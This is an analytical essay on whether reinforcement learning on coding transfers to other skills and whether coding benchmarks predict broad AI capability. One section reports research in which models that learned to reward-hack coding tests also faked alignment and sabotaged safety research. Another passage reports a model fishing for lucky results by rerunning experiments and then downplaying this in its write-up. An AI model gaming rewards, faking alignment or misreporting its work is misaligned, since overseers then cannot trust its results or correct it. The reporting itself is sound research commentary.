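Even if the gain in software came entirely from office practice, that would not show that coding practice improves office work. A habit of checking is easy to use in software, because a repository often comes with a test suite and the model learned the commands for running it long before this training. A model that learns from contracts to compare two records will still find tests in a repository. But a folder of supplier contracts has no test suite, so a model that learns from code to run the tests may have nothing to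 run there.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other, as it was between chat and mathematics in *Where and What to Reward?*. Surge's office tasks spanned 27 categories, so coding RL would have to produce the same breadth of benefit from a narrower range of work.

### When the tools and observations change

Habits carry over less well when a model is trained in one environment and then used in another with different actions and feedback. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 instruct models in five environments: simulated online shopping (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a Minecraft-style crafting game (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). None involves coding, so the study bears on coding RL only by analogy. The table shows scores for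 the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

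Copies gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment they trained in and 3.4 points in the others, a transfer ratio of about 0.08. Even this ratio overstates the transfer, because every kind of training raised the BabyAI score by 6 to 13 points. Excluding BabyAI, the average gain in unfamiliar environments was 1.7 points.

Some of the larger effects have plausible causes. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to search for a few key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search bar. Both environments reward this habit.

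Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list, a habit that made sense in BabyAI but hurt it on WebShop. But the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, which their explanation doesn't account for. With only one training run for each combination, it is hard to tell whether the drop reflects a general effect of listing actions or chance variation in one run.

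Surge's office model gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.5 on held-out office tasks, a ratio of about 0.33. The comparison is rough, since the office test had only 40 tasks. But the difference is in the direction the breadth view predicts, because each of Xi and colleagues' copies learned from one environment, while Surge's model used many tools in 27 categories. Surge's model was also far larger and newer, so breadth may not be the only reason.

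The two groups also disagree about checking. Xi and colleagues used another model to classify the trained agents' errors. In every setting, more than 10% of the errors were confirmation bias, in which the agent stuck with its first idea and didn't look for contrary evidence. They take this as a sign that training made the agents overconfident. But their breakdown covers only trained agents, in familiar and unfamiliar environments, so it can't show that the agents were less confident before training.

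The reward may explain much of the difference. Surge's graders checked many separate details of a finished piece of work, so an agent that reviewed its work was likely to get a higher reward. In a grid world, the agent has little to inspect once it has reached its goal. If so, agentic training teaches an agent to check its work only when checking raises the reward, and coding tasks with thorough hidden tests would teach this habit well. Neither group tested this explanation by varying the reward.

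### Code as a tool in mathematics and physics

A model can also learn to use code without any reward for the code itself. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained a model only on mathematics problems and let it run Python programs while solving them. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the tool calls were correctly formatted. The researchers also tested the model on GPQA (graduate science), TheoremQA (questions that require theorems) and WebInstruct (subjects from physics to philosophy).

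| Average of the three tests (%) | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, no RL | 44.7 | 51.8 |
| Tool, no RL | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Tool, after mathematics RL | 53.2 | 62.0 |

The untrained models did worse with access to Python than without it. They hadn't learned when or how to use it, and the instructions for calling it probably lowered their scores too. After RL, the average score was about 15 points higher at both model sizes than that of the untrained models with Python, and 8.5 and 10.2 points higher than that of the untrained models without it. In one chemistry problem, the trained model used Python to check its calculated gas pressures by putting them back into the equilibrium formula, which is a good way to check answers in general.

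The researchers conclude that the model learned how to use a tool rather than facts about a subject. That is probably part of the explanation, but the table doesn't include a model trained on the same mathematics without Python, and earlier experiments found that ordinary mathematics RL can also raise science scores substantially. It is also unclear whether the trained and untrained models had the same starting point, because the paper describes the untrained comparison models as instruct models but says that the RL began from base models.

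The interface made a large difference. The full method included a tool for submitting the final answer in a fixed form, which also ended the task. Without this tool, the 7-billion-parameter model's WebInstruct score fell from 73.6% to 64.9%, and its AIME24 score fell from 50.5% to 39.7%. The loss was at least as large in mathematics, the subject the model practiced, so a consistent interface seems to help with every subject, although Chen and colleagues (not the team behind *AceReason-Nemotron*) argue that their method matters especially for transfer to new ones. Some of the benefit may come from submitting answers in a form that the grader can read.

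BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (December 2026) tested a similar idea on a much larger model, using RL to train the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash on research tasks written by physicists. After training, the model scored 37.9% on Terminal-Bench 4, up from 35.8%, and 56.1% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, up from 51.6%.

The Terminal-Bench gain is only one or two tasks out of 66, and both baselines are published scores rather than BenchFlow's own runs. On GPQA Diamond, where BenchFlow ran both models in the same setup, the score rose only from 89.5% to 89.8%. The physics training also used mini-swe-agent, the harness whose only tool is the shell, and took its reward from programmed tests, so it shared much of its method with agentic coding RL. A small gain in coding is therefore unsurprising, and it is very weak evidence on whether training on software would improve physics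 research.

### Unwanted habits

Bad habits can carry over too, and reward hacking provides some of the clearest evidence of transfer out of coding. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the job, for example by changing a test so that a broken program passes. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of responses and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases, although nobody had trained it to do either. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers had given the model hints about how to manipulate the reward, so these figures don't show how often ordinary coding RL has such effects. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Persona Features Control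 Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o learned by imitation to cheat on coding tests but scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. Reward hacking also happens outside code. In its 2026 office study, Surge had to abandon an early reward for parts of an attempt because the model maximized that reward instead of finishing the task. Anthropic's researchers limited the wider harm by changing the training instructions so that cheating on a task no longer implied bad behavior in general, even though the model cheated just as often. How far a habit spreads may therefore depend partly on how the training instructions present it, as well as on how often the model practices it.

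## Whether fast coding progress signals broad capability growth

Coding scores could be a good guide to a model's other abilities even if coding RL had taught it nothing outside software. People often confuse two claims. The first is that a model that codes better than its predecessor will probably also do better at law or customer service. The second is that training on code caused the improvement in those other areas. Controlled training runs, such as those by Hu and colleagues, test the second claim. Benchmark tables and trend lines, which make up most of the public evidence, are relevant only to the first.

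Coding scores can rise much faster than broad capability, as an invented example shows. A developer releases three models, a year apart. Each year, more computing power and pretraining add 5 points each to the model's coding and law test scores. RL on code adds another 10 points to the coding score only, and RL on legal tasks adds another 5 points to the law score only.

| | Coding score | Law score |
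|---|---|---|
| First model | 30 | 40 |
| Second model | 45 | 50 |
| Third model | 60 | 60 |

The two scores are perfectly correlated, with law rising 10 points for every 15 in coding, even though coding practice contributed nothing to law. Now suppose that for the fourth model the developer gets 30 points from coding RL instead of 10 and drops the legal tasks. Coding rises to 95 and law to 65, but extending the old pattern would have given about 83 in law. Coding gains predicted law gains only while the developer kept improving everything in the same proportions.

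To find out whether coding training causes broader gains or coding scores only predict them, someone has to change the coding training and keep everything else the same. Developers of released models almost never do that, but companies that specialize in coding come close. If a specialist's model matches the leading models at coding but trails them on other tasks, its coding scores are a poor predictor of its broader ability. Comparing the model with the checkpoint it was trained from gives some idea of what the extra coding training caused.

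### How closely benchmark scores move together

Epoch AI has measured how similarly benchmarks rank the same models. It uses the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation is 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as it predicts its rank on a second coding benchmark.

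Much of this agreement exists because models have improved over time. Some benchmarks have scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models. Some pairs of benchmarks also have as few as five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated tests would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Chance can't produce a median that high over more than a hundred pairs, but it makes the correlation for any one pair unreliable.

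Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, relates the pattern to Spearman's *g*, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Among eight AI benchmarks, all 28 pairs were positively correlated. The models date from 2019 to 2025, so general improvement over time inflates these correlations too.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has since set a record of 174. Separate indices for mathematics and software use the same scale, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its other scores would suggest. But these two indices use a subset of the general index's benchmarks, which guarantees some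 agreement between a model's software and general scores.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same data more closely using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible. The best sum accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight, including science questions (0.30 for GPQA Diamond) and software issues (0.23 for SWE-bench Verified). The analysis filled in many models' missing scores using similar models, which probably made the pattern look tidier than it is.

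The next-best sum was only borderline significant. It gave high weights to agent tasks, including computer use, and negative weights to video questions and the hardest mathematics. Claude models scored at one end and OpenAI's at the other, which explains "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models at the time weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

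The analysis offers two explanations of why one number captures so much of models' benchmark performance. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on many kinds of tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark results would look about the same in both worlds.

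Controlled training runs show that coding and mathematical ability are partly linked. Code-only RL improved both in *Magistral*, which shouldn't happen if the abilities are separate, but it improved coding and not mathematics in *Falcon-H1R*, which shouldn't happen if they are a single ability. Benchmark scores therefore move together partly because of transfer and partly because developers work on many things at once, and correlations can't show how much each contributes.

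Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual ability that no developer has trained for. If scores on that test also followed the general pattern, that would be good evidence for the deep world. Such a test is difficult to design because nobody outside the laboratories knows what the models were trained on.

### How fast task length grows in each domain

Correlations show whether abilities rise together but not how fast each one rises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures growth by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to its successes and failures:

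*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(*t*/*h*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would succeed on 35% of tasks that take 200 minutes and reach 80% only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

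METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared domains by applying nearly the same curve to existing benchmarks. The last column converts the doubling times into growth per year.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| Contest mathematics (a mock AIME) | between 50 and 200 minutes or more | about 3 months | 16-fold |
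| Software, contest mathematics and science questions together | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | 4- to 64-fold |
| Computer use in a browser or on a desktop | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | measured differently | about 20 months | 1.5-fold |

In these figures, coding is ahead of computer use but not of mathematics, which had similar time horizons and may have grown slightly faster. The 50-fold gap between coding and computer use is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at one doubling every four months, which is close to METR's estimate of about two years. Self-driving doesn't trail coding by a fixed time, because the gap would widen about fivefold every year if both trends continued.

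*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that equal growth rates mean equal progress. Its reanalysis of 228 software tasks and 26 models found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time people need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon for computer use started at only a couple of minutes. If the same pattern holds there, its fast doubling happened partly in the easier range and could slow later.

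Errors in timing people are probably too small to explain the gap between coding and computer use. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, found that doubling times for METR's tasks changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. It also found that an error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is large but far less than the 50-fold gap. The computer-use estimates have other weaknesses, though. For some benchmarks, including OSWorld, METR had only overall scores and had to assume the value of β. OSWorld's developers also traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

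Computer use has since improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as one of that model's main strengths, and OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, against 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Computer use may be following coding after a delay, but developers also bought a lot of computer-use training, which could also explain the improvement.

The domains METR could compare are a favourable sample, because benchmark tasks are easy to run and score and therefore easy to train on. These tasks involve almost none of the skills of nurses and managers. METR's own software tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models do much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

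METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addressed part of this by adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report, adds that some other capabilities were still growing exponentially. Low scores on two new tasks can't show whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding or merely started lower.

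It is also disputed whether software benchmarks predict real work in software and research. When the Epoch Capabilities Index launched, 5 points on it corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, Fable 5.2's score of 174 would put it nearly five doublings above GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, or at about 64 hours. Nobody has confirmed a horizon that long, because METR's task suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours, as METR warned in May 2026.

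In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of this kind with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the old pace, so real work might just lag the benchmarks by that long. But Naam also reports that the gap is widening, and a constant lag would keep it the same if horizons grew steadily. Some of the gap must come from the tasks, because an hour of work inside a company is messier than an hour-long benchmark task, so the ratios are only rough.

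### Models that specialize in coding

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released SWE-2 in September 2026. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes applying coding RL to Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already been through a lot of agentic coding RL. The table shows scores in percent for SWE-2, its starting model, its predecessor and four competitors. FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark.

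| | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 74.1 | 89.9 | 57.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 | 91.4 | 55.8 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 73.0 | 92.8 | 27.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0 | 67.5 | 88.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5 | 72.7 | 88.8 | 37.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 68.5 | 88.3 | 21.5 |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 81.5 | 7.6 |

SWE-2 nearly matches Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode and beats it on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but scores less than half as high on Terminal-Bench 4. That last gap is about 19 of the 66 tasks, or more than three standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. Terminal-Bench 4 covers software, science, machine learning, operations, security, hardware and media, according to Mehta and colleagues.

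Predicting Terminal-Bench 4 performance from FrontierCode scores alone would have badly overestimated SWE-2. Yet the rank correlation between the two benchmarks over these seven models is 0.82, higher than Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in the same category. Even when two benchmarks correlate highly across many models, a prediction from one to the other can be very wrong for a single model, most likely one whose developer concentrated on one kind of work.

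It is tempting to conclude that Cognition's coding RL gave narrow gains. The comparison with Kimi K3 doesn't support that. SWE-2 gained 5.8 points over its starting model on FrontierCode and exactly the same on Terminal-Bench 4. Kimi K3 was already 34.3 points behind Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4 and only 6.7 behind on FrontierCode, so equal gains closed most of one gap and about a sixth of the other. The imbalance existed before Cognition started. (The gain on Terminal-Bench 4 is only about four tasks and could be chance, though all four scores rose.)

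So SWE-2 is a case where prediction fails and transfer, within technical work at least, may be fine.

SWE-2 may trail Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4 because the tasks are long and difficult, rather than because they cover a broad range of subjects. Terminal-Bench 2.1 also includes scientific computing, security and data science, and SWE-2 has the highest score in the table there. Terminal-Bench 4 is far harder and allows up to eight hours per task. Before Mehta and colleagues trained it, Kimi K2.7 Code solved none of these tasks, despite doing well on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores by domain would help to settle this. If SWE-2 trails Fable 5.1 by as much on the software tasks as on the hardware and media ones, the problem is difficulty. If it keeps up on software alone, the problem is breadth.

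Grok 4.6 has a similar profile, scoring 48.0% on FrontierCode and 20.3% on Terminal-Bench 4. xAI offers the Grok models as general assistants, so the pattern is evidently not limited to companies that sell coding tools. Cognition may also benefit from having developed FrontierCode, since its idea of good engineering presumably influences both the benchmark and how it trains its models, but that wouldn't raise Grok's score.

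All four tests involve writing commands or code on a computer, so even Terminal-Bench 4 is very different from law or customer service. A better comparison would test a coding variant and its general sibling, such as one of OpenAI's Codex models and the GPT model released alongside it, on medicine, contracts and writing. If the coding variant did better at code and no worse at anything else, specialization would have done no harm. If it also did better at the other tasks, that would be some evidence for the general-skills view. But the developer would have to disclose what else it changed, because a coding variant may have had less general training as well as more practice with code.

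### What has kept pace with coding, and what hasn't

By late 2026, progress in mathematics and abstract puzzles had kept up with progress in coding. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. These scores are weak evidence of transfer from coding, because answers in both can be checked automatically and developers can train on such problems directly.

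The most surprising lag is in AI research, since so much of that work is programming. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test where a model must invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published. The published technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the technique, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

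GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the published technique's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for its method slowing down training and for improvements outside the rules. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved none of the published technique's gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but later mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

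A lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had apparently memorized the published technique during training and still couldn't match its results. Fable 5.1 began to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. Writing the code was presumably the easy part for a model that does so well on FrontierCode. Judging whether a disappointing experiment reflects a bad idea or a bad setup seems to be a different skill. But InnovationEval has covered only one technique so far, and Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

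Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had models do tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. A November report by Hong, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

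Models also seem poor at learning from their own experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models improve with practice in a benchmark where they repeatedly play the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Coding benchmarks would rarely expose this weakness, because a model starts each task fresh.

### The case for and against coding as an early sign

The best argument for treating coding as a leading indicator is that a new training method should first improve the work that is easiest to practice, then other work as developers build environments for it. Computer use, which lagged coding by about two years, fits this account. The argument requires only that developers keep widening their training, which they have strong commercial reasons to do, and not that coding skill transfers to other work. Widening the training is costly, though. According to the analysis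 of "Claudiness," in a contingent world "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for."

A skeptic can reply that coding leads because of features that other work lacks, so there's no reason to expect other abilities to follow on schedule. METR's self-driving figures show slower progress where practice is slow and mistakes have serious consequences, and judging research directions may be more like driving than coding in these respects. Coding scores also become a less reliable sign of general ability when customers and investors treat them as a measure of it. Developers then have an incentive to put more effort into coding than into anything else, and the earlier relationship between progress in coding and progress in other work no longer holds.

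Both arguments seem right about different kinds of work. Coding progress is a reasonable predictor of progress on digital tasks with checkable results, where developers can use the same training method, but a poor one for work that depends on unwritten knowledge or on judgments that take months to prove right. A coding gain is also much stronger evidence of broad growth when the developer's other scores are rising too than when the developer specializes in code.

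Coding can cause broad progress without any transfer inside the model, because coding agents can speed up AI research, and faster research can produce models that are better at everything. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR examined this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have been surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions multiply, AI alone would account for a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times.

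Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is compatible with the poor results on InnovationEval, because an agent that can't invent a training method may still save researchers a lot of time by running their experiments. But faster research improves only what a company chooses to work on, so computer use and judgment could start to catch up with coding or fall further behind, depending on whether Anthropic spends the saved time on them or on better coding agents.
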